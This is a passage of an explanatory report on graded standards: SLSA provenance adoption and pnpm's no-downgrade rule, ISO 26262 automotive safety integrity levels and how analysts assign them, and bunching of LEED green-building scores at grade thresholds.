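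Version 1.0 also split the scheme into tracks, each covering one part of the supply chain. Previously, a project had to meet requirements for source code, builds, provenance and general security to reach a level, so better builds alone did not raise its level. A lone maintainer with nobody to review changes could not reach Level 4, however good the builds were. Lodato and Wheeler (2023), in *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments*, expected the split to make adoption easier.

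SLSA originally had only a Build Track. Version 1.2, published in 2025, added a Source Track, which covers matters such as a project's change history and the continuous enforcement of its rules for making changes. Build Level 4 has not returned. Hermetic builds remain on a list of ideas for future versions, as do reproducible builds, which produce an identical file each time someone repeats them with the same inputs.

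#### Retreat or a way to win adoption?

Dropping Level 4 probably changed little in practice. For *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), Williams and Migues interviewed 61 practitioners at nine security-focused companies in 2022 and 2023 and scored each company's progress on 73 tasks from 0 (not started) to 1 (implemented). Reproducible builds averaged 0.03. Like the third tier in the two-firm example, the old Level 4 seems to have been too demanding to affect what companies did.

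It is less clear that the change made adoption easier. The Rust Foundation's *SLSA++ A Survey of Software Supply Chain Security Practices and Beliefs* reports a 2022 survey of 167 software professionals, conducted while the decision was under discussion. Respondents rated hermetic and reproducible builds the most difficult practices, which seems to support deferring them. But how often they used a practice was significantly related to how useful they found it, and had no significant relationship with how difficult they found it. One respondent said provenance produced "a ton of paperwork" and did little to prevent attacks. The sample was small and not representative, so difficulty may have mattered more than the survey could detect.

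Complaints from the same period also suggest that Level 4 was not the main difficulty. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) sorted 1,523 GitHub issues from 2021 to 2023 by topic. About 900 concerned complex implementation, mainly producing provenance and maintaining the tools for it. Only 19 concerned two-person review, which Level 4 required. However, few of these projects may have been attempting Level 4, and those that gave up on SLSA early would not have filed issues. Even so, version 1.0 kept the provenance requirement, which had caused many of the complaints.

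The deferral reduced what SLSA required, in the hope of wider adoption. The Source Track is evidence that the designers intended to restore at least some of the requirements they had dropped. Any later growth in adoption is hard to attribute to the smaller specification, because build platforms were making provenance much easier to produce over the same years.

### How many packages have provenance

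Two studies give very different figures for how common package attestations are. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked whether the latest release of each package in four registries had an attestation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled packages that release regularly and checked whether any of their releases had provenance.

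| Study | Packages covered | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | All packages on crates.io (Rust), npm, PyPI and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Santos-Grueiro | npm packages with at least four releases from April 2024 to September 2026 | 43% |
| Santos-Grueiro | PyPI packages with at least four releases in that period | 40% |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular npm packages that met the same condition | 51.4% |
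| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly drawn npm packages that met the same condition | 25.9% |

Inactive packages explain most of the gap. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7 percent of the randomly drawn candidates had enough releases to qualify. If 25.9 percent of those active packages have provenance and the inactive ones have none, about 3.5 percent of all packages have it, which is within the range Solarin and colleagues found. The calculation is rough, since the 13.7 percent covers five registries and the 25.9 percent covers only npm, but it suggests the two studies' results are consistent.

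The higher figures also reflect deliberate oversampling of popular packages, which are more likely to have provenance. The sample excluded about half of the popular candidates because they released too rarely, so even the 51.4 percent is not the share of all popular packages. Counting any release rather than the latest makes less difference. Of 188 packages that had ever published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, only 19 (10.1 percent) later published one without it.

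Companies that sell software were further behind when Williams and Migues held their interviews. Delivering provenance to customers averaged 0.08 out of 1, although US rules were starting to require it of government suppliers. Williams and Migues suggest that practitioners may still have regarded such tasks as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced. Buyers had written CMM Level 3 into individual contracts, which gave suppliers a stronger reason to comply. The interviews are now at least three years old, and adoption may have risen since.

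#### Whether provenance improves the builds

Projects with provenance seem to have better builds, but provenance is seldom the reason. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source and match the results to the published files. To separate the effect of the attestation from that of the project, they processed the attested packages twice, once using the source code location given in the attestation and once inferring it from ordinary clues such as version tags.

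They could match far more of the attested packages than of the others, even without using the attestations. The difference ranged from 16.5 percentage points on RubyGems to 39.9 on PyPI. Using the attestations added at most 3.6 points and made the results slightly worse on RubyGems. Careful projects adopt provenance, much as India's better software exporters were more likely to seek a CMM rating.

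The failed matches show some of what was lost when SLSA dropped Level 4. Solarin and colleagues examined attested packages whose rebuilt files differed from the published ones and identified 185 causes. The most common, with 47 cases, was a different version of a build tool or dependency. The old Level 4 required projects to lock those versions in advance. Genuine provenance can therefore leave out what an outsider needs to repeat the build.

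### What build platforms supply by default

To reach a higher CMMI level, an organization has to change how its own people work. With SLSA, a build platform can do most of the work needed to reach a higher level for every project that uses it. The specification encourages this approach, in which experts examine a few platforms closely and tools then check the many packages those platforms produce.

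GitHub says that a project using its attestations on GitHub's own machines reaches Level 2 "by default." But the project must first add the attestation step, so Level 2 is the default only for projects that have already decided to have provenance. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, surveyed the documentation of 20 build and release platforms and found that none produced provenance as standard, though six, including GitHub, offered it as an option.

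To get from Level 2 to Level 3, a project only has to move its build steps into a reusable workflow, a script that many repositories can share, and have that workflow generate the attestation. GitHub gives users a command that accepts a file only if a particular workflow signed it. A company's security team can write the workflow once and raise every repository that uses it to Level 3.

Some SLSA developers are more cautious about such claims. In the online discussion *Comparison to new GitHub Artifact Attestations*, they rated GitHub's tool at Level 2 and their own ready-made workflows at Level 3. A user asked whether a project could claim Level 3 with GitHub's tool if it avoided a risky type of input. One developer thought not, because a level applies to the builder, and outsiders should not have to inspect each project's workflow before trusting it. On that view, a shared workflow may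 justify a Level 3 claim within a company, but a customer who has never seen the workflow has less reason to accept the claim.

Software vendors can also pass on a high level to their customers. Chainguard sells ready-made software containers. Its announcement *Proven, not promised* reports that the assessment firm Coalfire found the company's build system to meet Level 3, and every customer gets the benefit without doing anything.

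A project's level depends less on its maintainers' ambition when the build platform generates the provenance. Nearly all the signed provenance in Santos-Grueiro's samples came from GitHub's build service, so many of these packages are probably at Level 2 because that is the level the service provides. This is a guess, since neither uptake study counted packages by level. If it is right, GitHub could move more packages to Level 3 by changing its standard setup than by persuading maintainers one at a time.

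### Declared and published evidence in 30 repositories

Azarang also tested whether projects that adopt attestation tools publish the evidence those tools are supposed to produce. The test covered 30 public GitHub repositories, of which half were known adopters of attestation or SLSA tools and half were popular projects with frequent releases.

Azarang rated each repository twice on a scale from 0 to 4 that does not correspond to SLSA levels. The intended rating came from the project's build configuration and the realized rating from its published releases. For a rating of 2, a release must pass an automated check. For a 3, the result of the check must also be tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact file, so nobody can swap in another file unnoticed.

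All 15 adopters intended to reach level 3, as expected from how Azarang chose them. Five reached it, and two fell short because their files had fingerprints but no attestations that Azarang could find. The other eight could not be rated. Seven of them published only source code on GitHub and sent their built packages to registries that Azarang did not examine.

Five of the seven projects that outsiders can check succeeded, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. Azarang decided to treat source-only releases as undetermined only after the first round of grading, which turned several apparent failures into unknowns. The change was reasonable, since the missing attestations may well exist on the registries. AI models graded the projects in two independent passes. Many of the lower ratings differed between the passes, but the five successes were the same in both.

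The result is better than the Pentagon's findings about CMMI suppliers, some of whom did not use their rated processes on new contracts. An automated build either produces a signed record or doesn't, so a project has less room to prepare for an assessment and then relax. The main problem in Azarang's sample was that users could not find the evidence where the project promised it.

### pnpm's no-downgrade rule

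In November 2025, pnpm, a program that developers use to install npm packages, introduced an optional setting called "no-downgrade." When it is on, pnpm refuses to install any release of a package that has weaker evidence than an earlier release.

The original version of the rule has three ranks, from lowest to highest: no evidence, provenance, and trusted publisher. A release has the highest rank if an automated workflow registered with npm published it under the workflow's own identity instead of using a maintainer's password or token. An attacker who steals a token can upload a malicious release directly, but that release will often lack the evidence that the project's normal workflow leaves, so the rule treats a drop in rank as a possible takeover.

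#### What the rule blocks

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule in September 2026 by trying to install the latest versions of 1,997 packages. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages (1.6 percent) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6 percent). In most cases the package itself was acceptable, but it depended on a release that pnpm refused.

More than half of the 92 failures came from backports, which are fixes that maintainers apply to older versions of their software for users who have not upgraded. One backport caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023, the maintainers of semver, a package with about a billion downloads a week, released version 7.5.2 with provenance to fix a security flaw. A month later, a maintainer applied the fix to the older 6.x series by hand and published it as 6.3.1 without provenance. Because pnpm compares releases by date, it blocks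 the security fix.

Users have responded by making exceptions. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned the rule on, and 37.1 percent of them exempted at least one release. Of these repositories, 994 exempted semver 6.3.1 by name, which is fairly safe. Another 290 exempted whole packages, which leaves them open to later attacks on those packages.

#### What the rule catches

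The rule can detect an attack only if an earlier release of the package had provenance or a trusted publisher. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, 289 (17.5 percent) met this condition. That share is uncertain because two large campaigns accounted for about half of the 289. Excluding those campaigns lowers it to 9.3 percent.

Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and included 41 malicious releases. The rule would have flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. The rule checks only whether provenance exists, so a new release of a package that had provenance before can pass with provenance from a repository that the attacker controls.

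Refusing to install any release less than a day old is a simpler precaution and would have stopped more of the attacks. Half of the malicious releases were online for about three hours or less, so the delay would have kept out 36 of the 41. The no-downgrade rule would have caught the other five, so it is useful as a second defense against attacks that go unnoticed for longer.

The obvious ways to reduce false alarms have drawbacks. If pnpm compared each release only with earlier ones in the same series, up to 59 of the 92 failed installs would succeed, but 3 of the 17 malicious releases would also get through. One of these is a March 2026 release of the popular package axios. Attackers published it in an older series where the maintainers had also released by hand, and the available records of the attackers' release and the maintainers' release looked almost the same. Exempting releases more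 than a year old removes all the failures among popular packages, but recent backports still fail.

#### The incentive to climb

The rule keeps packages from falling below the rank they have reached, but it gives maintainers no reason to aim higher. Once a package publishes provenance, it must keep doing so, even for an urgent fix to an old version. A package that has never published provenance cannot fail the check, so maintainers who are unsure they can keep up the stricter practice have a reason not to try it.

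Later versions of pnpm added a rank for staged releases, which a maintainer approves with a second login step. Santos-Grueiro found seven recently updated packages that installed under the old ranking but failed under the new one. Five failed because the project had staged one release and then gone back to its usual automated process. There is no evidence yet that maintainers avoid provenance or staging for this reason, and few may know that the rule exists.

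Projects can also make the commitment themselves. npm and crates.io let maintainers refuse any upload made with a token, which makes a stolen token useless. Of 26 sampled Rust packages with a trusted publisher, 18 had turned this on. After adopting trusted publishing, the 26 packages made only 3 of their 519 releases with a token, so the restriction would have inconvenienced them very little. In the reconstructed attacks, it would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that relied on a stolen token alone, but not the other 21, because those attackers had taken over the maintainer's whole account.

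## Automotive integrity levels: ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its first edition came out in 2011 and its second in 2018. The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a motor controller that accelerates the car when the driver hasn't touched the pedal. Engineers give each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the least strict requirements to D for the strictest, and the safety requirements for preventing the hazard get the same level. Engineers mark hazards that need no ASIL as QM, for quality management, because the company's ordinary quality processes are enough.

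A carmaker bases an ASIL on how dangerous the malfunction would be, rather than choosing it as a goal, as a contractor might choose CMMI Level 3. A carmaker with thousands of QM ratings therefore hasn't necessarily settled for a low standard. The risk is that it rates hazards too low, because it also pays for the work that a high rating requires.

### From a hazard to a level

Analysts first list the driving situations in which a malfunction could hurt someone. They then rate each situation for severity, exposure and controllability. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the classes in the 2011 edition:

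| Class | Severity (S): how bad the injuries could be | Exposure (E): how often drivers are in the situation | Controllability (C): how many people could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate | Less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | Severe, but survival is probable | A few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more |
| 3 | Fatal, or survival is uncertain | Once a month or more | Less than 90% |
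| 4 | No such class | Almost every drive | No such class |

According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, adjacent classes of exposure or controllability differ about tenfold in probability. Each scale also has a class 0, and a hazard rated 0 on any scale needs no ASIL.

The standard combines the three ratings in a lookup table, but *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut based on adding up the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is QM. Of the 36 possible combinations, 18 give QM and only one gives D.

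For example, in the US Department of Transportation study *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System*, Becker, Nasser and Attioui (2020) assessed the risk of an electric car's motor driving the car when it shouldn't. One situation they considered was heavy traffic at 100 to 130 km/h, with good visibility and a good road. They rated exposure E4 because this situation takes up more than 10 percent of average operating time, severity S3 because a crash at that speed could kill, and controllability C3 because a rear-wheel-drive car would be hard to control. The three ratings add up to 10, so the level is ASIL D.

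Suppose another team estimates that heavy traffic at those speeds takes up slightly less than 10 percent of operating time. Exposure then drops to E3, the sum to 9 and the level to ASIL C, although the car and the fault are the same. Becker and colleagues would also have assigned ASIL C to a front-wheel-drive car, which they considered easier to control (C2).

ISO 26262 gives a hazard the highest level found in any situation, so a lower rating for one situation doesn't always lower the hazard's level. Becker and colleagues used 69 situations, and a company trying to avoid ASIL D would have to lower every rating that produced a D. Describing situations more narrowly could help, since each added condition makes a situation rarer. When Becker and colleagues considered a loss of power at very high speed in heavy traffic, poor visibility and slippery conditions, they rated exposure only E2, which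 gave ASIL B. The hazard still got a D because of other, more common situations.

*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development according to ISO 26262* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) explains that the 2018 edition also requires analysts to choose the higher class whenever there is reasonable doubt. If they merge several similar safety goals, the combined goal takes the highest ASIL among them.

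### What a lower level saves

The ASIL determines how strongly the standard recommends particular development methods. Khastgir and colleagues give the recommendations for testing individual units of software:

| Test | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the requirements | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Check the interfaces | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
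| Introduce faults deliberately | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Measure the use of memory and other resources | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Compare the code's behavior with that of the design model | Recommended | Recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Moving from ASIL D to ASIL C weakens the recommendation for two of the five tests. Comparing the code with the model, which Khastgir and colleagues single out as a considerable cost, stays highly recommended until the level falls to B. If a hazard is rated QM, a company has no ISO 26262 requirements to meet for it.

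Khastgir and colleagues write that the industry is "always driven towards lower ASIL values" to keep development costs down, and that this can make ratings inconsistent. Schranner and colleagues repeat the claim, citing them. The incentive is plausible, and AI developers have a similar one not to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But neither group measured how much a lower ASIL saves or whether the potential saving changed anyone's rating.

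### How far analysts disagree

Khastgir and colleagues tested whether experts would give the same hazard the same integrity level. They recruited 12 people with experience in automotive safety assessment, eight of whom had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups of four and rated two malfunctions of a small driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. They repeated this over four 25-minute rounds. For the last two, the researchers supplied rules for choosing the severity and controllability classes.

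| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without rules | A, B and C | QM, A and B |
| 2, without rules | C, C and QM | A, A and QM |
| 3, with rules | Three different levels, at most two steps apart | Three different levels, at most two steps apart |
| 4, with rules | Up to two steps apart | A, A and A |

In round 2, two groups thought that the pedestrian hazard called for the second-strictest level, while the third thought it called for none of the standard's requirements. The rules did not help at first. The groups had the same members in rounds 2 and 3 but agreed less once they had the rules.

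Even the agreement in round 4 was partly accidental. All three groups gave the braking hazard ASIL A, but one rated its severity S2 and the others S1. The level depends on the sum of the severity, exposure and controllability ratings, so the group that chose S2 must have given a lower combined rating for exposure and controllability.

The experiment probably exaggerates the disagreement in ordinary projects. The groups had little time and limited information, and a pod without a steering wheel is a poor fit for a scale based on what drivers can do. The four rounds also reused the same 12 people in different groups, so they are not separate samples. On the other hand, the participants had no budget to protect. In round 2, a different group chose QM for each of the two hazards, which looks more like honest disagreement than a habit of rating low.

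Exposure caused more trouble than the researchers had expected. They had given no rules for it because they thought every group would choose E4. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), one source of confusion is that analysts can define exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by its share of operating time. A driver may reverse out of a parking space on almost every trip, which suggests E4. But if reversing takes 10 seconds of a 20-minute trip, that is less than 1 percent of the time, which suggests E2. A fault rated S3 and C3 would therefore be ASIL D under the first definition and ASIL B under the second.

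Becker and colleagues ran into the same problem, though they weren't studying it. Analysts on their team disagreed about exposure and controllability, and so reached different levels for two of the seven hazards. The report lists both hazards at ASIL C, with a note that objective data to settle the disagreement were not readily available.

The most recent evidence is more reassuring. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard cases from real automotive projects, all involving drivetrain force the driver did not ask for. After a training phase, two engineers reviewed each case independently. They agreed on about 90 percent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

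These engineers had advantages over the groups in the pod experiment. They had practiced on difficult examples, were looking at one familiar kind of malfunction, and were reviewing analyses that project teams had already completed. The 90 percent figure covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and many of the ratings were QM, which makes some agreement likely by chance. Training and a shared routine probably reduce disagreement, but we can't tell from this study how closely two teams would agree if each started from scratch.

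Wu and colleagues also asked nine language models, including GPT-5.5, to rate the cases. Given a few solved examples, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9 percent of the cases that the experts had rated ASIL A, B or C. When the researchers told the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent overall and from 10.8 to 39.2 percent among ASIL C cases. The models also rated some cases too high. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 meters ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts thought most drivers could avoid a collision (C1) and arrived at ASIL B, but a model chose C3 and arrived at ASIL D. A company that lets models like these draft its ratings could end up with too many at QM even if nobody tried to save money.

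### SAE J2980 and other shared tables

One remedy is to give every company the same worked examples. *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (J2980, 2023), a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, presents a method for determining ASILs, with example results. It covers only systems that control a vehicle's motion and only hazards that involve collisions. The contents list of the 2015 edition includes guidance on severity and worked examples for steering and propulsion. A team rating a steering fault can therefore start from an example that other companies also use, and can be asked to explain why its own rating is much lower, if it is.

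J2980 leaves a good deal to judgement. Khastgir and colleagues found that the 2015 edition had a single table linking speed and type of collision to severity, and no guidance on rating exposure or controllability. Schranner and colleagues considered the table's two factors too few to determine severity objectively. Companies can look up exposure classes for common driving situations in a catalogue from the VDA, the German carmakers' association. Schranner and colleagues used it to rate a tight turn on a slippery city road E3 and driving straight ahead on a normal road E4.

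Controllability is the hardest of the three to assess. Its boundaries are set at 90 and 99 percent, but Becker and colleagues found no public data for assessing it, and ISO 26262 does not define what an average driver can do. Companies often rely on expert opinion instead. Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, point out that the industry's code of practice accepts expert reviews of controllability but sets no quantifiable requirements for them.

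Detailed rules can also fail. In the pod experiment, controllability ratings varied more after the groups received the rules. The researchers had shortened the rules for the workshop, and the experts filled the gaps with their own assumptions, for example about the type of collision. Some of the rules were also odd. With less than 6 meters and less than a second to a collision, they rated a pod below 11 km/h as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h, even when both could brake equally hard. Teams that followed the rules exactly would have agreed on a rating that may well be wrong.

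A more drastic option is to drop the two factors that cause the most argument, exposure and controllability. Van Eikema Hommes (2012), in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a set of slides from a US government research center, suggested considering severity alone because estimates of exposure can be subjective. But companies would then have to spend as much on a fault that is dangerous a few times a year as on an equally severe one that is dangerous on every drive.

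### Splitting a requirement between two parts

Once a hazard has its level, engineers can lower the level of individual parts through decomposition. They replace one safety requirement with two redundant requirements, each sufficient to achieve the safety goal, and assign them to independent parts of the system. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, written B(D). The D in brackets shows reviewers that the part belongs to an ASIL D function.

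A safety requirement might say that the motor must not drive the car forward while the driver is braking. A main controller could cancel the request for power, and a separate device with its own brake sensor could cut the current to the motor. If either works, the car is safe, so there is a reasonable case for building each to a less demanding standard than a part that had to do the job alone.

The case depends on the two parts not failing together. Suppose each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both parts fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. If the parts share a power supply that fails once in a million trips and disables both, the function fails about 100 times as often. ISO (2018) therefore puts the analysis of dependent failures in the same part of the standard as decomposition, a part ISO has listed for revision since July 2024. *ASIL-Decomposition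 and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that both requirements keep the original ASIL when engineers cannot assign them to sufficiently independent parts.

The term "ASIL decomposition" may encourage mistakes. Ward and Crozier (2012), in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*, prefer "requirements decomposition," because engineers split the requirement and the lower level is only a consequence. FS Micro's *Article #299*, a post about their paper on a Japanese engineering site, reports that people often ask how to turn an ASIL D safety goal into ASIL B elements, as if the lower level were the purpose. Engineers can't validly assemble an ASIL D function from ASIL B parts without considering whether the parts are redundant and independent. According to the post, Japanese engineers ask the same question, and the mistake is common in the industry.

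FS Micro's *Article #303* examines a faulty example of a car that steers with both its front and rear wheels. The example splits an ASIL D requirement to control the car's direction into one requirement for the front wheels and one for the rear, and gives both the lower level A(D). But if the front wheels jam at full left, the rear wheels can't keep the car on course. Both sets of wheels also take commands from the same electronic control unit, so a fault there would affect both. The two requirements should therefore have stayed at ASIL D.

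The same post corrects an arithmetic mistake that makes redundancy look better than it is. Some engineers multiply the failure rates of the two parts, but a rate per hour times a rate per hour gives a figure per hour squared. They also need to multiply by the vehicle's lifetime. If each part fails once in a million hours and the lifetime is 10,000 hours, the correct result is about one failure in 100 million hours, rather than the one in a trillion that the mistaken calculation gives.

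In these accounts, practitioners describe errors they have encountered, but they do not count how often the errors reach production cars. The accounts are still the most direct evidence that some engineers start with the level they want and work backwards.

### The levels that companies assign

No study has shown that carmakers systematically assign hazards lower ASILs than they warrant. Companies seldom publish their hazard analyses, and there is no public register of ASILs like the lists of CMMI ratings.

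The cases that Wu and colleagues collected give a partial view of real projects. Their ratings are heavily skewed toward QM, and none is higher than ASIL C. Becker and colleagues rated a very similar malfunction, uncontrolled propulsion, at ASIL D, but the two sets of ratings measure different things. Each of Wu and colleagues' 3,000 cases is a single driving situation, and many are probably harmless, while Becker and colleagues reported the worst result for each hazard. Of their seven hazards, three were rated ASIL D, three ASIL C and one ASIL B. The vehicles may also have differed, and in the highway example front-wheel drive alone reduced the rating from ASIL D to ASIL C.

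Some pressures also push ratings too high. Becker and colleagues found that taking the worst case can be too strict for a feature that works only in some situations. A hill holder, which stops a car from rolling backward on a slope, operates only when the car is standing still. As part of the accelerator system, it would inherit ASIL D from the hazard of uncontrolled propulsion, but the situations in which it operates justify only ASIL B. They suggest rating such features only on the situations in which they operate. This would justifiably save money, provided the feature cannot act at higher speeds.

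Liability may push in the same direction. Van Eikema Hommes listed it among the reasons to standardize ratings across the industry, along with the effect of development costs on competition. If one carmaker rates a fault C and another rates it D, the first will find its rating harder to defend after an accident. The slides contain no cases or figures, so it is unclear how often concern about liability outweighs the savings from a lower level.

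Van Eikema Hommes noted that carmakers assigned inconsistent levels to the same supplier's component. Some of this inconsistency is legitimate, because the danger from a faulty component depends on the car it is used in. A supplier can also assume a level and develop a component before knowing which car will use it. The standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context," and Omnex's training course *ISO 26262 2018 Overview for Engineers* (2019) has a chapter on these elements.

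If two customers ask a supplier for an ASIL B component and a third asks for ASIL D, the supplier may find it cheaper to build one ASIL D version than to maintain two versions. The ASIL B customers would then get the stricter component too. A demanding buyer could thus raise the standard of other companies' products, much as a build platform can raise the SLSA level of every project that uses it. There are no figures on how many suppliers do this, and a supplier with mostly ASIL B customers could just as well decline the ASIL D order.

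### What independent reviewers can catch

ISO 26262 requires confirmation reviews, in which people who did not do the work check important documents such as the hazard analysis. The reviewers can work for the same company if they are sufficiently independent of the project.

Such reviewers can find a level that doesn't match its three ratings, a merged safety goal that didn't keep the highest ASIL of the goals it combines, or two supposedly independent parts that share a power supply. Some of these checks are mechanical; for example, Wu and colleagues checked all their cases against the standard's lookup table.

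A debatable rating is much harder to challenge. If the analysts chose E3 and gave a sensible reason, a reviewer who would have chosen E4 cannot easily tell whether they were cutting costs or saw the situation differently. The pod experiment suggests that competent people often differ by at least that much. The rule about reasonable doubt gives the reviewer an argument for the higher class, but someone still has to decide which doubts are reasonable.

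Reviewers can also miss what the analysts left out. Becker and colleagues first listed driving situations based on the experience of safety experts, as is usual. They then had the list compared with every combination of factors such as speed, traffic and visibility, which revealed situations the experts had missed. A reviewer who read only the original list would have had trouble noticing the gaps.

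Van Eikema Hommes warned in a set of slides that people checking a finished safety argument are prone to confirmation bias and know the design less well than its developers. The slides recommend that an independent team do its own hazard analysis instead of reviewing the existing one. Such an analysis comes close to a blind second rating, which would directly test whether developers assign lower integrity levels than they should. Khastgir and colleagues considered a second team impractical for carmakers because of the time and staff it would need.

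A smaller version of the test might be affordable. Each hazard takes the level of its worst situation, so a second team could rate only the few highest-rated situations for each hazard, plus a sample of those marked QM. Researchers could also give engineers from other companies the situations from the 3,000 cases that Wu and colleagues published, without the original ratings. If the original ratings were consistently lower than the new ones, that would be the first systematic evidence of classifying down.

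## Green-building grades and measured bunching at thresholds

The US Green Building Council publishes the scores behind its building grades, whereas carmakers seldom publish their hazard ratings. The council's certificate, Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), dates from 1998 and has four grades, each requiring a minimum number of points. Researchers can therefore use the scores to see whether builders earned just enough points for a grade or exceeded the minimum.

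### How a building earns its grade

Builders earn points for site choice, water use, energy, materials and indoor conditions. They must reach a minimum in each category but can earn the rest wherever it is easiest. A point for bicycle racks costs much less than a point for cleaning up a polluted site. A building can earn up to 69 points under version 2 of the rules for new construction, which most of the research covers. It needs 26 for Certified, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

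The council reviews the documents for each point separately and initially rejects many claims, so project teams often aim slightly above the threshold. If a building has 41 points, the extra points may therefore be a safety margin rather than a sign that the owner wanted to do more than Gold requires.

Higher grades cost more. Rysman, Simcoe and Wang (2020), in *Differentiation Strategies in the Adoption of Environmental Standards*, cite estimates that Certified adds 0.7 percent to the cost of a building, Silver 2.1 percent, Gold 4.4 percent and Platinum 6.5 percent. They also cite a finding that offices with a green rating rent for about 3 percent more and sell for about 16 percent more than similar buildings.

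### Counting buildings on either side of a line

Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014), in *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, examined the scores of 5,238 buildings certified under LEED version 2. Gold was the most common grade (39.7 percent), followed by Silver (34.3 percent), Certified (20.8 percent) and Platinum (5.3 percent). Most builders did not settle for Certified, the lowest grade, but they stayed close to the minimum score for the grade they earned.

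| Threshold | Two points short | One point short | Exactly at the threshold | One point over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver (33 points) | 96 buildings | 66 | 494 | 430 |
| Gold (39 points) | 150 | 48 | 523 | 437 |
| Platinum (52 points) | 6 | 1 | 65 | 65 |

Matisoff and colleagues estimated how many buildings the thresholds had moved by removing the scores next to each threshold and fitting a smooth curve to the rest. The curve represents what builders would have done if the 39th point were worth no more than the 38th. When they removed one score on each side of a threshold, 1,013 more buildings than the curve predicted were at a threshold or one point above it, about 19 percent of the total. Removing two scores on each side raised the figure to 1,415, or 27 percent.

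The estimate is weakest at the bottom of the scale. Buildings that fail to earn a certificate do not appear in the data, so there are almost no scores below 26 points to fit the curve to. If the excess at 26 and 27 points is left out, the lower estimate falls to 16 percent. Because uncertified buildings are missing, it is also impossible to tell from the scores how many owners the Certified grade attracted who would otherwise have done nothing.

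The grades almost certainly cause the bunching. Matisoff and colleagues tested an arbitrary score of 43 and found no jump there. The council later moved the thresholds to 40, 50, 60 and 80 points on a new scale, and Rysman and colleagues found that 849 commercial buildings clustered at the new thresholds. The pattern extends beyond companies seeking higher rents. By the lower estimate, the excess was 18 percent among for-profit owners, 19 percent among government agencies and 22 percent among nonprofits.

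### Climbing to the line or stopping at it

A builder can end up at exactly 39 points, the threshold for Gold, by adding points or by dropping them. One who would have earned 37 points if there were no grades may add two to get Gold. Another who would have earned 43 may drop four that bring no further reward. Matisoff and colleagues emphasize the first case and conclude that one building in five is greener because of the thresholds, but the number of buildings at 39 includes both kinds.

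In an invented example with ten buildings and thresholds at 30 and 40 points, builders up to three points short of a threshold climb to it and those one or two points over drop back to it, so both groups end up at the threshold.

| Points without grades | Points with grades | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| 28, 29 | 30, 30 | +3 |
| 31, 32 | 30, 30 | −3 |
| 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 37, 38, 39 | 40, 40, 40 | +6 |
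| 41, 42 | 40, 40 | −3 |

The grades raise the average from 35.2 to 35.5, making the buildings slightly greener. But the total points earned above the last threshold each builder passed fall from 35 to 5. If the builder at 35 also dropped to 30, the average would be 35.0, lower than without grades. A researcher who saw only the final scores would find nine buildings exactly at a threshold but couldn't tell that five had climbed and four had dropped.

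The LEED scores suggest that some projects climb to reach a threshold and others stop soon after reaching it. Around the Gold threshold, there were about 280 fewer buildings at 35 to 38 points than the more conservative curve predicts, which is consistent with climbing, and about 460 fewer at 41 to 51 points, which is consistent with stopping. These numbers don't reliably show the relative size of the two effects, because Matisoff and colleagues left out the crowded scores and then scaled the curve up to the full number of buildings, which raises its predictions at all other scores.

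The thresholds raised scores only slightly, even if every excess building at a threshold climbed to reach it. Matisoff and colleagues attribute between 1,570 and 4,190 extra points to the thresholds, or 0.3 to 0.8 points per building across all the buildings, on an average score of 37.

Many owners may have designed their buildings to meet a particular threshold from the start. Corbett and Muthulingam (2007), in *Adoption of Voluntary Environmental Standards*, studied all 442 buildings that LEED had certified by then. They found that neither the value of the label nor the practical benefits alone could explain the pattern of points, but the two together could. They also found tentative evidence that owners choose a grade first and then select points to reach it.

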